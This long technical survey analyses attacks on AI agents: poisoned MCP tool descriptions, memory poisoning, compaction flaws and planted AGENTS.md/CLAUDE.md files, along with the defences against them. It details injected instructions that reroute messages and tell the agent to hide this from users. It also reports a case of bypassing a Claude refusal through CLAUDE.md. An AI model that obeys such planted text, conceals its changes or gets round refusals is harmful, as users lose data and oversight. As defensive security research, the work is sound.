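Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) shows that a tool description can direct the model to forward the whole conversation to the attacker when the user types an ordinary phrase such as "thank you". The trigger can also be text that looks like an API key, so that the attacker receives only conversations likely to contain something valuable.

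In that attack, the model still has to send data to the attacker's own tool. *MindGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting poisoned tool descriptions, studies attacks in which the attacker's tool never runs. Its description makes the model misuse someone else's tool, either by calling one unrelated to the user's request or by calling the right one with altered inputs. The second variant is harder to notice because the user asked for that call.

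### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs had demonstrated the second variant in April 2025. Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer connected an agent in Cursor, a code editor, to two MCP servers. One was whatsapp-mcp, a server the user trusted, which could list chats and send messages. The researchers controlled the other, which offered a tool that returned a fact of the day.

At installation, the fact tool's description was harmless, and the user approved it. The second time the server started, it supplied a different description under the same tool name. The new description contained instructions for the model to replace the recipient of any outgoing WhatsApp message with the attacker's number, on the pretext that this was a relay, and to append the list of chats if the agent had already fetched it. It also included an instruction not to mention any of this to the user.

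When the user next sent a message, the agent called the genuine WhatsApp tool with the attacker's number and the chat history already in the prompt. It never called the fact tool. Because the data left through WhatsApp, the app's encryption protected it until it reached the attacker.

Cursor did show a confirmation box before sending. The recipient appeared as a bare phone number, which few people would recognise as wrong, and the message appeared to be just "Hi". The stolen text was far to the right on the same line, and Cursor showed no scrollbar. (Limits of human approval come up again with files planted on a developer's computer.)

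The researchers also tried the attack without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message with similar instructions. The wording that had worked in the tool description failed in the message, so they had to adapt it to look like the end of one entry in the list of chats. The agent then leaked the user's contacts. They guessed that developers train models to give tool outputs less authority than tool descriptions, and that outputs are also less prominent in the prompt. If so, a server operator can inject instructions more easily than a stranger who sends a message.

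### Why authenticating both servers does not help

The WhatsApp attack would still work if both servers proved their identity with certificates and the client held a separate, short-lived token for each. The attacker operates the fact server, which the user installed, and supplies its description. Authentication would only confirm that the description came from that server.

Authorisation does not stop the attack either. The token for the fact server gives no access to WhatsApp, but the fact server only needs to add a paragraph to the prompt, and no service checks a token when the model reads it. WhatsApp's server then receives a request from the correct client, which holds a token that permits sending messages.

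A March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol specification describes an application that runs one client for each server and keeps security boundaries between servers. These boundaries prevent the fact server from calling the WhatsApp server or reading its traffic. But the application then combines text from both servers into one prompt, and the model acts on all of it. Invariant Labs dismissed sandboxing the malicious server as a remedy because the attack was in its text and its code did nothing harmful.

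If the agent's task is to read and send WhatsApp messages for its user, the attack still works with ideal credentials, because an ordinary messaging scope allows sending to anyone. A token valid for only one recipient would have blocked messages to the attacker's number, but a component other than the misled model would have to work out the intended recipient from the user's request.

The confused deputy section of the Model Context Protocol security guidance covers MCP servers that stand between clients and another company's service, where a malicious client can obtain an authorisation code without the user's proper consent. Stricter OAuth checks address that problem but not the WhatsApp attack, in which the agent is the confused deputy and its OAuth exchanges can all be valid.

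### postmark-mcp

In September 2025, the security firm Koi found a malicious server outside the laboratory. The server was a package called postmark-mcp, published on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. It let an agent send email through Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software. According to Koi, the developer had copied code from Postmark's genuine repository. The first 15 versions worked as advertised.

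Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put the developer's address in the blind-copy field of every email, so copies of password resets, invoices and internal memos went to an outside server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates this release to 17 September. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, followed on 26 September. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but this did not remove copies already installed. Postmark said that it had no connection with the package and that its own services were unaffected.

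The number of victims is uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that about 20% were in active use, and estimated that some 300 organisations were sending between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT gives just over 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared, which is hard to reconcile with 1,500 a week over any long period. One organisation can also account for many downloads, so the figure of 300 looks like an upper guess.

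The agent called the MCP server's tool to send an email, and the tool sent it with an extra recipient that the agent could not see. The theft did not involve misleading a model, and the same line of code would have worked in any email program.

If the server's task is to send the company's email to whoever needs it, the attack still works with ideal credentials, because the malicious code is the program that legitimately holds the credential. The attack would fail only if the email service restricted recipients to a fixed list. That restriction is workable for internal alerts but not for invoices to new customers.

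### Tools written to be chosen

The tool description in the WhatsApp demonstration contained instructions that an attentive reader would find strange. In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could succeed without such instructions. Their malicious tool has a plausible name, an ordinary description and a valid list of inputs, all written to make the model choose it over legitimate tools. The inputs include personal details about the user.

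They produced the tools by trial and selection. A language model writes a batch of candidate tools. The attacker offers each candidate to an agent alongside normal tools, over a fixed set of queries, and records *p*, the share of queries on which the agent picks the candidate. Each candidate then gets the score

*p* + *λ*(*p* − *p*₀)

where *p*₀ is the share for the earlier tool from which the language model derived this one, and *λ* sets how much an improvement counts. The best candidates become the starting point for the next batch, until one is chosen often enough or the attacker reaches a limit on rounds. The attacker needs no access to the internals of the target model.

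The experiments covered ten simulated work settings, such as IT operations and portfolio management. Each agent had an invented user profile with 11 personal details and a system prompt that prohibited disclosing them. The attacker knew the agent's field and available tools in the targeted version, but neither in the untargeted version. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool.

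| Model | Targeted | Targeted, through MCP | Untargeted | Untargeted, with a warning in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 95.6% | 84.5% | 83.1% | 60.8% |
| LLaMA-3.3 70B | 94.8% | 85.8% | 76.6% | 57.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 94.5% | 88.2% | 39.0% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 81.1% | 23.1% | 11.2% |

The abstract's range of 81% to 95% applies only to targeted attacks. When the attacker did not know the agent's field, success depended heavily on the model. Mo and colleagues describe prompt-level defences as nearly useless, which is fair for targeted attacks but too harsh for untargeted ones, where an instruction to reject suspicious tools cut the success rate against GPT-4o-mini by about half. Rewriting the user's query, the other defence they tried, made little difference to either kind of attack, as one would expect when the user's query is harmless.

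Two other results are more troubling than the headline result. Targeted attacks barely needed the optimisation, because a language model prompted to write an appealing malicious tool already achieved success rates between 72% and 90%. Once an agent had picked the tool, it nearly always filled in the personal details, despite the system prompt. In the undefended runs, the share of requested inputs that agents supplied was within two percentage points of the success rate for every model.

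The tests used small or mid-sized models, all now old, and simulated tools, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a 2026 model would choose such a tool. But the attack does not depend on a model mistaking data for instructions, because the model is supposed to choose tools by their descriptions. The malicious tool also needs no credential for the user's data, since the agent passes the data in as an input.

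### Pinning, renewed consent and separation

Pinning is the obvious defence against a tool description that changes after approval. When the user approves a tool, the client stores a cryptographic fingerprint of its name, description and input schema. Each time the server sends its tool list, the client recomputes the fingerprint and withholds the tool from the model if it has changed. An unofficial guide, *MCP Security Best Practices*, recommends pinning server versions, comparing tool schemas on every update and reviewing descriptions before trusting them.

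This would have stopped the WhatsApp attack at the second launch. Without it, the user had approved a description that the model no longer received. Invariant Labs reported in April 2025 that some clients showed the description at installation but did not notify users when it changed.

A pinned definition sometimes has to change because developers fix mistakes and add inputs. With renewed consent, the client shows the user the new text and asks for approval again. This works best if the client shows only what changed. Most people who read the change would find a new paragraph about WhatsApp odd in a tool for daily facts, but users who are asked to approve harmless edits every week will stop reading them. A company can have its security staff review each change once for all employees.

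Pinning the definition does nothing about code. In postmark-mcp, by Koi's account, version 1.0.16 added the blind copy and "Nothing else changes", so the fingerprint of the tool's description would have stayed the same. Pinning the package version would have protected anyone already on an earlier release, at least until they chose to update. Someone installing for the first time in late September would have pinned the malicious version. For a server that runs on its operator's own machines, the user cannot pin the code at all. (Checking plugin code before it runs is a problem of its own, which the coding-agent cases raise.)

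Separation keeps text from one server out of the prompt in which the agent uses another. If the fact tool had run in its own session, the model reading its malicious description would have had no WhatsApp tool to misuse. This protects the user even when a description is malicious from the first day, which pinning cannot do. However, the agent can't combine the servers, which is much of the reason for having a common protocol. In their March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers observe that users routinely mix tools from several servers, which makes risk "a property of the session, not of any single server".

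| Case | Pinned definitions and renewed consent | Servers in separate sessions |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub issue | No effect, as no definition changed | No effect, as one server read and published everything |
| WhatsApp, changed description | Stops it, unless the user approves the new text | Stops it |
| WhatsApp, injected message | No effect | No effect, as only the trusted server took part |
| postmark-mcp | No effect on the changed code; pinning the package version protects earlier installations | No effect on the emails it sends |
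| Attractive Metadata Attack | No effect, as the definition never changes | Limits the data within the tool's reach |

Access also has to be separated by data as well as by server. GitHub's server alone gave the agent a stranger's issue, the private files and the means to publish them, so separating it from other servers would not have stopped the attack. The one-repository token helps because it divides the access within that server.

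### What the MCP specification requires

The current Model Context Protocol specification, dated 28 July 2026, uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations that developers may set aside for good reason. Under its rules for tools, servers must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. Clients should ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, validate results before the model receives them, and keep logs. There should always be a person who can refuse a call.

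A malicious server can ignore every requirement placed on servers, so protection has to come from the client. The specification mostly makes recommendations for clients rather than setting requirements. Those recommendations would have had mixed results in the two demonstrations. Cursor showed the inputs of the WhatsApp call, but not in a form that a person could check. Validating results against a schema can confirm that the body of a GitHub issue is text, but not that the text is safe for an agent to read.

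The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires clients to treat annotations, the labels a server uses to mark a tool as read-only or destructive, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The overview of the November 2025 version recommends the same caution for descriptions of tool behaviour in general. But as gkanellopoulos points out in *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, the overview also acknowledges that MCP cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level. A client that distrusts a description still has to show it to the model for the tool to be useful. In effect, the rule requires clients to decide which servers to trust, and the MCP maintainers write that in practice most clients treat installation as the sign of trust.

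The Model Context Protocol's rules for tools do not require a client to pin a tool's definition or to ask for consent again when the definition changes. They explicitly allow a server's list of tools to change over time, and recommend that servers that support change notices send one to subscribed clients. The notice does not show whether the new text is harmless, and an attacker's server need not send it. The protocol's list of changes since November 2025 includes stricter checks on which authorisation server issued a response and a rule that clients must not reuse credentials with a different authorisation server. It also includes rules for caching tool lists, but nothing to protect the integrity of tool descriptions.

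Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March 2026. One, written by GitHub and OpenAI staff, would add labels for trust and sensitivity. A client could use these labels to detect that a session has taken in outside text and require approval before any data leaves. The maintainers warn that an untrusted server can supply false labels, and that anyone who needs a guarantee against data theft should rely on network controls or a sandbox. Those controls would have to be selective, because in the WhatsApp and GitHub cases the data left through services that the agent needed to do its job.

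## Attacks that persist in an agent's memory

An injected email or issue affects an agent only while its text is in the prompt. If the agent has a memory, the harness may save something drawn from that text and put it back into prompts weeks later, after the user has deleted the email. The attacker then has to succeed only once. In the later session, the planted text appears among the agent's own notes rather than in a message from a stranger.

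### How a stranger's text becomes a memory

An agent's memory is ordinary storage, such as text files or a database. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle with two functions. Before session *t*, the harness takes the user's request *x* and retrieves related context *c* from the memory *M* that the previous session left:

*c*ₜ = retrieve(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

It puts this context into the prompt with the request, and the agent does its work. Afterwards the memory system updates itself from the whole session, including whatever the tools returned:

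*M*ₜ = update(*M*ₜ₋₁, session *t*)

Memory systems differ most in how they update what they store. Mem0 has a language model extract short facts, A-MEM writes linked notes, Graphiti builds a graph of entities and relations, and Letta keeps a memory hierarchy and loads its core into every session.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four occasions on which an agent writes to memory:

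- Someone tells it to remember something. This should be the user, but the model may also obey a web page.
- The system prompt contains a standing rule, such as to save anything relevant, and the model decides that some text qualifies.
- The conversation ends or grows too long for the prompt, and a model condenses it into a summary. This is called compaction.
- The agent finishes a task and saves the steps as a procedure for next time.

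A memory update usually loses the origin of the text, although the session's log still shows which words the user typed and which came from a tool. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a web page states that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication. If the model saves this, the store contains a statement about the user's preferences, with nothing to show that someone else wrote it. Compaction can have the same effect even when nobody has asked for anything to be saved, because the summarising model reads messages, documents and tool results together and writes one account of them in its own words.

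Some harnesses then give the stored text more authority than it had when it arrived. HERMES, one of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, alongside the developer's instructions. The other, OpenClaw, retrieves memories only when it calls a search tool.

### MemoryTrap in Claude Code

Cisco found a way to plant lasting instructions in the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A Cisco researcher calls the flaw MemoryTrap in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post for OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks.

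Claude Code keeps notes about a user's preferences and projects in files named MEMORY.md. In the version that Cisco tested, the harness loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt. The attack reached them through a routine piece of work:

1. The user asks the agent to set up a code repository that the attacker has prepared.
2. Claude offers to install the packages that the project needs, and the user agrees.
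3. The package manager, npm, lets a package run its own script during installation. The attacker's script overwrites the memory files of every project on the machine.
4. The script also changes Claude Code's global settings, so that a command runs before every prompt and adds its output to the model's context. A further change, to the user's shell configuration, turns automatic memory back on at each launch in case the user has disabled it.

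The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a fixed phrase, and Claude followed it on every prompt. They then planted false security advice and asked where to store an API key. Claude recommended a source file that would go into the shared repository, advised against the usual safer places and gave no warning. The researchers did not measure a success rate for either demonstration.

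Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. Cisco says this significantly reduces the problem, since memory files no longer have the same priority as the model's core instructions. Cisco describes no change to the settings file or the shell configuration. Anthropic considers the machine's user fully trusted, so it allows scripts running as that user to change settings and memories, and it holds users responsible for vetting the packages they install.

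A script with the user's rights could have stolen keys or altered code directly, without involving a model. Using the memory files made the attack last longer, because the agent would still have given bad advice in every other project even if the developer had deleted the repository that afternoon.

If the agent's task is to set up the repository, the attack works even with ideal credentials, because it doesn't rely on a stolen or overly broad token. Confining the installation script to the project's folder would have been more effective, because the script could not then have reached the other projects' memories or the global settings.

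In 2024, before MemoryTrap, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. He later showed that a planted memory could make the ChatGPT app for Mac send a user's future conversations to his server.

Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with Cisco's Idan Habler, describes MemoryTrap as a poisoned memory that can spread across sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that handle part of the main agent's task). In its own account, Cisco demonstrates the spread across sessions and projects on one machine, and mentions insecure practices reaching teammates only as a possible consequence. That could happen without another attack if a colleague's agent reads code or notes that the poisoned agent wrote.

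### Poisoning through content the agent reads

In MemoryTrap, the attacker's code wrote directly to the memory files. Other attackers can only place text where an agent will read it and hope that the agent saves it. Dash and colleagues tested this weaker form of attack in 3,240 cases, with the attacker's text in a document, email, web page or tool result. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, a second model checked whether the agent's memory contained the attacker's instruction. If it did, the researchers opened a new session with a related request and checked whether the agent followed the instruction.

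OpenClaw stored the instruction in 34% of cases on average, and the stored instruction influenced the next session in 17% of those. HERMES stored it in 67% of cases, and it influenced the next session in 65% of those. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% against OpenClaw and 43% against HERMES. HERMES saves more freely and automatically loads what it saved, and both behaviours also make an agent useful over a long project.

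The gap was widest for false statements that contain no command, such as a network guide claiming that staff routinely re-enter their passwords at a certain address. OpenClaw stored 8% of these and HERMES stored 64.5%. For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers put the attacker's text in a block labelled as untrusted, which gave the agents a warning they might not get in practice.

Yang and colleagues tracked the text for longer. They appended an attacker's instruction to one tool result in the first session, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems when all the tasks in a series came from the same field. The last column shows results for instructions that a language model had tuned to each memory system through repeated trials.

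| Memory system | Some trace stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Attacker's aim carried out in later tasks | Same, with tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Four of the five systems stored some trace of the attacker's text in nearly every run, so the differences between those four arose later. Graphiti returns only the relations in its graph. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, it had stored the attacker's text word for word, but the relations it returned omitted the instruction. With the untuned text, the agent acted on the instruction in only about a quarter of the tasks in which it was retrieved, and in fewer with Mem0.

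These stores were empty at the start. In a more realistic test, Yang and colleagues first filled them with about 50 ordinary conversations and then mixed together tasks from all four fields. The attacker succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. With Memora, however, the attacker succeeded at least once in 45% of the task series, and a single success is enough to redirect a payment.

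### Attacks that need a shared or writable store

Much of the earlier research assumed that the attacker had more access. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls this impractical, because the attacker needs access either to the memory store or to the agent itself, which would require the user's credentials. That criticism is fair for a personal assistant, but less so for a company agent that pools what it learns from all its users.

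*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) presents an attack called MINJA. The attacker is an ordinary user who only asks questions. Each question includes extra text with reasoning steps that lead the agent to connect one item with another, such as one patient's number with a different patient's record. The agent writes out the connection itself, and the harness saves the exchange as an example. The attacker repeats the question with less of the extra text each time, until a question that looks normal produces the same reasoning. When someone else asks about the first patient, the harness may retrieve the planted example and the agent may copy it. The attack reaches that person only if the harness saves both users' exchanges in the same store.

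Many memory systems rewrite or discard what they receive, which is a further obstacle for attackers. *MemPoison* (2026) addresses systems that store only selected content. In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed records to survive rewriting and used them to change an agent's choice of tools. The agent had to choose between a safe tool, such as one that reads a server's logs, and a hazardous one, such as one that shuts the server down. The attacker planted three false records among 300 genuine ones. They were presented as a fact, an incident report and a policy, and all favoured the hazardous tool without ordering the agent to use it.

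When the attacker could write directly to the memory store, the agent chose the hazardous tool in 70% to 86% of tasks on one benchmark and 50% to 72% on another, across ten models that included GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. Most of the other attacks tested did worse. The main comparison did not include an unpoisoned agent, so some of these choices could be mistakes the agent would have made anyway. Three records of the same kind succeeded in 59% of tasks, compared with 79% for the mixed set of a statistic, an incident and a rule, presumably because the mixed records look like independent evidence.

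Zhang and colleagues also used MINJA's method to deliver the records through conversation, and the success rate fell by only about ten percentage points on average. The attacker in these tests knew how the memory system processed text, which is realistic for open-source software but less so for a private product.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the highest success rates in *From Storage to Steering*, using a method they call a memory control flow attack. They stored a rule in the agent's memory, such as always using a particular risky tool, then cleared the conversation and gave the agent a harmless task. GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the risky tool in 97% to 100% of trials, compared with 0% when the memory was empty or held a harmless preference. When the memory held a preference for a faster payment procedure, the models skipped or reordered safety steps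 in 53% to 69% of trials.

These figures show that a stored rule is very effective once it is in place, but they do not show how an outsider would get it there. In the published examples, the rule arrives as a message from the user asking the agent to save a preference, and the system prompt tells the agent to follow stored preferences. An agent that then uses the tool is doing what both its developer and its apparent user asked. Removing the prompt's explicit permission to put preferences before default guidelines lowered the rates only slightly, to between 94% and 100%.

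| Attack | What the attacker needs | With ideal credentials |
|---|---|---|
| MemoryTrap | A package that the user installs | Still works |
| Text in a page, email or tool result, as Dash and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested | An agent that reads it and saves part of it | Still works |
| MINJA, and MemMorph through conversation | An account on an agent whose users share a store | Still works if the task needs a shared store; otherwise fails |
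| MemMorph with direct writing | Write access to the store | Fails, because an outsider should not have it |
| Memory control flow attack, as tested | A message that the agent accepts as the user's | Fails if it takes the victim's account; in a shared store, the same as MINJA |

### Credentials expire and records remain

Suppose the company's support agent keeps a memory. On Monday, a ticket includes a false note that refunds for disputed charges should go to a certain account for checking. The agent saves this as company procedure, and its token expires within the hour. On Thursday, a different staff member asks it to handle a disputed charge. The agent gets a new token, correctly scoped to Thursday's work, and the harness retrieves the note.

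Shortening the token's life or revoking it does not stop this attack. Revocation worked against the Drift theft because the attacker's access consisted of the tokens, but a poisoned record takes effect with whatever permissions the agent holds when it retrieves the record. These may be wider than on the day of the attack. If the agent reads the attacker's ticket on Monday with a token that covers only reading tickets, and retrieves the poisoned record on Thursday with a token that covers refunds, the attacker gains a power the agent did not have on Monday.

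The delay also makes the theft harder to investigate. Thursday's log shows the right agent, the right staff member and an ordinary ticket. The cause is in Monday's session, and nothing links the two sessions unless the harness recorded where the note came from.

How long a record stays dangerous depends on the memory system. In series of up to 60 sessions, Yang and colleagues found that the effect faded in four of the five systems as other records accumulated. In the fifth, Letta, it continued to affect around 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, which is consistent with Letta loading core memory every time. MemMorph's three records still succeeded in 43% of tasks after the store grew from 300 genuine records to 2,000.

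Telling the agent about the mistake may not help. Xu and colleagues had the user tell the agent, after the first misuse, that they wanted the safe tools. The agent returned to the risky tool in every trial, because the correction entered the conversation but did not remove the rule from the memory store.

### Compaction and what the user authorised

Compaction creates a related problem within a single long session, where it can corrupt the authorisation decision itself. Some defences against prompt injection derive permissions from the user's request. In Progent, for example, a model reads the request and lists the tool calls that the request justifies, and a separate program blocks all others. Access decisions normally lack information about purpose, and this method supplies some of it, provided that the text Progent reads really is the user's.

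Progent derives its policy from the user's request, which it looks for in the user message. After compaction, that message is often a summary written by the model. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and in every one the harness inserted the summary as a user message. In one of their examples, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. A transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user's question does not call for one. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and the new policy that Progent derives from the summary permits the transfer.

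Recent models usually flag an injected instruction when they summarise it, and the policy derived from the summary then excludes the attacker's account. They rarely flag false data. In one test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number and contained no instruction. After the agent's context was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The policy derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When a stronger model derived the policy, it allowed the payment in 59% of cases. A policy derived from the user's words never allowed it.

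Fei and colleagues also prove that better summaries cannot fully solve this. Let *p*_L be the probability that the policy accepts an account number when a legitimate source wrote the record containing it, and *p*_A the probability when an attacker did. For any system that sees only text, without a separate record of who wrote it,

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they can always be told apart. An attacker who copies the format of a genuine notice brings the distance close to 0, and the system must then accept false notices about as often as real ones.

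Their remedy gives the agent and the authorisation system different inputs. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and carries the messages through compaction unchanged. Before the policy model derives the next policy, a gate checks that every message is present, unaltered and in order. The policy model receives only those messages, or nothing if a check fails, while the agent still reads the summary. With the gate in place, no attacker's action succeeded in 40 replayed attacks in which the agent worked from the summary.

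The gate protects only what the user has stated. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives, the gate will allow payment to a false account, so someone has to authenticate the notice. Progent's own integrations, however, derive the policy once, at the start, so a later summary cannot change it. Fei and colleagues derived a new policy for each request because the fixed one was impractical. Agents completed the second of two tasks in 7 of 60 sessions under the fixed policy, and in 41 of 60 with a new policy for each request.

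### Defences for memory and what they cost

Filters are the easiest defence to add. Dash and colleagues tested four injection detectors, and the best caught 68% of poisoned inputs and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. It caught 84% of poisoned inputs that contained a recognisable command or pattern, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or procedures. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help. Checking the stored records has similar limits. A language model that audited the store for suspicious entries reduced MemMorph's success rate from 79% to 55%.

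**Origin labels** address the cause, because a plausible false record differs from a true one mainly in who wrote it. They work only if the harness attaches them when it writes the record and a program enforces them afterwards. Xu and colleagues tested a weaker version, which kept developers' rules and users' preferences in separate stores and told the model that the rules take priority. Models still sometimes chose the risky tool, even with the labels in their context. With one software framework, the separation cut the rate to 8% for GPT-5 mini and 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With another framework, the rates were 6%, 58% and 100%, respectively.

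The compaction gate leaves nothing to the model's judgement, and it costs little. Its checks take less than half a millisecond per request. When the harness presented the summary as a tool result, agents completed 19 of 40 tasks with the gate and 18 without it. They completed 27 when there was no compaction at all, so the loss of usefulness came from the summary and not from the gate. (What a system should do with labelled data in general is a larger design question.)

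**Restricted writes** limit what enters memory. OpenClaw's more cautious saving is one reason for its lower rates, though Dash and colleagues did not measure how much this reduces its usefulness. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the malicious rule survived in 61% to 64% of cases when the agent summarised text before saving it, down from nearly all cases, but it worked whenever it survived. A stricter policy would save only what the user typed or approved. This would exclude most text from web pages and emails, but the agent could no longer learn from a document without asking, and the approval box would have the same weaknesses as the one in the WhatsApp demonstration.

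**Separate stores** for each user stop MINJA and the conversational version of MemMorph from reaching anyone but the attacker. This is the only memory defence that ordinary identity controls can provide, because the store can check whose record a session is requesting. However, the agent can no longer apply what it learns from one customer's problem to another's. Separate stores also do not protect against a poisoned email in the victim's own mailbox.

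**Expiry** only partly suits the pattern that Yang and colleagues found. Deleting unconfirmed records after ten sessions would end the attack's lingering effect in Letta. In the other systems, the effect is strongest during those first ten sessions, before the records would be deleted. Agents also copy what they retrieve into new records. With tuned text, 37% to 63% of the later sessions in which the poison resurfaced involved such a copy, depending on the memory system. If each copy gets a new date, the instruction can outlast any limit, so copies would have to keep the original record's date.

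The same copying complicates **rollback**. Deleting the original record leaves the records derived from it in place. Restoring the whole store from a snapshot removes them, but it also removes everything legitimate the agent has learned since. Choosing a clean snapshot also requires knowing when the poisoning happened. After MemoryTrap, restoring clean memory files would not have been enough, because the attacker had also changed the global settings and the shell configuration, which are stored outside those files.

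## Instruction files planted on a developer's computer

Besides the notes it saves in its memory, a coding agent reads instructions that developers write in the project's folder, in a text file usually called AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes an attacker's AGENTS.md file that the security firm found in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. A website can save a file to that folder without the user's permission.

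### How a text file causes code to run

An agent working on a project needs to know how to build and test it and which conventions to follow. According to IT Brew's *How to guide a coding agent*, AGENTS.md is an open standard for this guidance, and tools such as Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI read it automatically. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that agents treat the file as trusted context by design, like a project's other configuration files. Prompt Security, a security vendor, objects that the standard has no security model and does not distinguish documentation from privileged instructions.

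Text can have more effect in such a file than in the conversation. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* summarises a case from the security firm Check Point, in which one person used Claude Code to help break into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies. Claude at first refused to take part. The intruder then put instructions for penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's security) into CLAUDE.md, and Claude adopted them in every later session. The agent ran 5,317 commands across 34 sessions. The intruder was the agent's own user, but someone who plants a file in another person's folder gets the same advantage.

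Operating systems ask for the user's approval before they run a program downloaded from the internet. They don't check text files this way, because a text file cannot run. But with a coding agent, a sentence in the file can lead the model to propose a command, which the harness then runs under the user's account. If the command installs a package, the operating system detects only the developer's usual package manager running.

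### The file on the customer's computer

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that Forever's software stopped a coding agent as it tried to install function-color, a malicious npm package. The package, which npm has since removed, belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, traced the install instruction to an AGENTS.md file written for Codex and disguised as engineering guidelines.

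Nobody knew how the customer's file had reached the computer. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* notes that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save downloads without prompting for a location, so a web page can place an AGENTS.md file in Downloads unnoticed. The news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration of this with a harmless file, so the method works, but there is no evidence that the customer's file arrived that way.

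NVIDIA's security testers had earlier written a malicious code library that created an AGENTS.md file while Codex was setting up a project. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of its summary. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI replied that this added little to the risk of a compromised library. That was fair, since the attacker's code was already running, but it does not apply to the Downloads route, where the attacker starts with only a text file.

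The attack also requires the user to start the agent in Downloads. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. In Forever's data, about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads at least sometimes, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 launches of Claude Code from that folder. If a customer is a whole company, one developer is enough to include it in that half, so the share of developers who do this could be much smaller. About a quarter of agent sessions open a browser, so an agent might itself visit the page that saves the file.

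Attackers have also used other kinds of project file. Google Cloud describes a supposed coding challenge that contained a malicious tasks.json file, which a code editor reads when the user opens the folder. The file led to the download of code from GitHub, and antivirus engines missed it for several days. Google linked the attack to a threat actor it already tracked.

### The tests on Codex and Claude Code

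Weizman and Samet tested the customer's file on Codex. In most tests, they replaced the package with a harmless one that opened a calculator. They ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. Whatever task they gave Codex, it first added a server to its own settings and then installed the package. Help Net Security reports that the attack succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. The new setting applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened.

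The file's length helped. It contained 13 KB of dull engineering guidance, whereas Codex refused a short request to install the package.

To find out whether other agents had the same problem, Weizman and Samet then wrote a CLAUDE.md file of their own. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes the customer's file as an attempt to steal session tokens as well, but the token theft came from the researchers' file. Claude Code was much harder to mislead, and the attack that worked was quite different:

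1. The user starts Claude Code in the folder. The planted file contains a request for a small change of settings, presented as the company's internal gateway.
2. Claude saves the change. The setting now gives the address of the researchers' server in place of Anthropic's.
3. The next time Claude Code starts in that folder, it sends its requests to the researchers' server. Each request carries the user's login token.
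4. The researchers present the token to Anthropic's real service, which treats them as the user.
5. Their server also replies in place of the model. It can return commands to run with the sandbox turned off, and Claude Code carries them out.

The token was valid, and Anthropic had issued it to the right person. Claude Code exposed it only because someone had changed where the program sent its requests.

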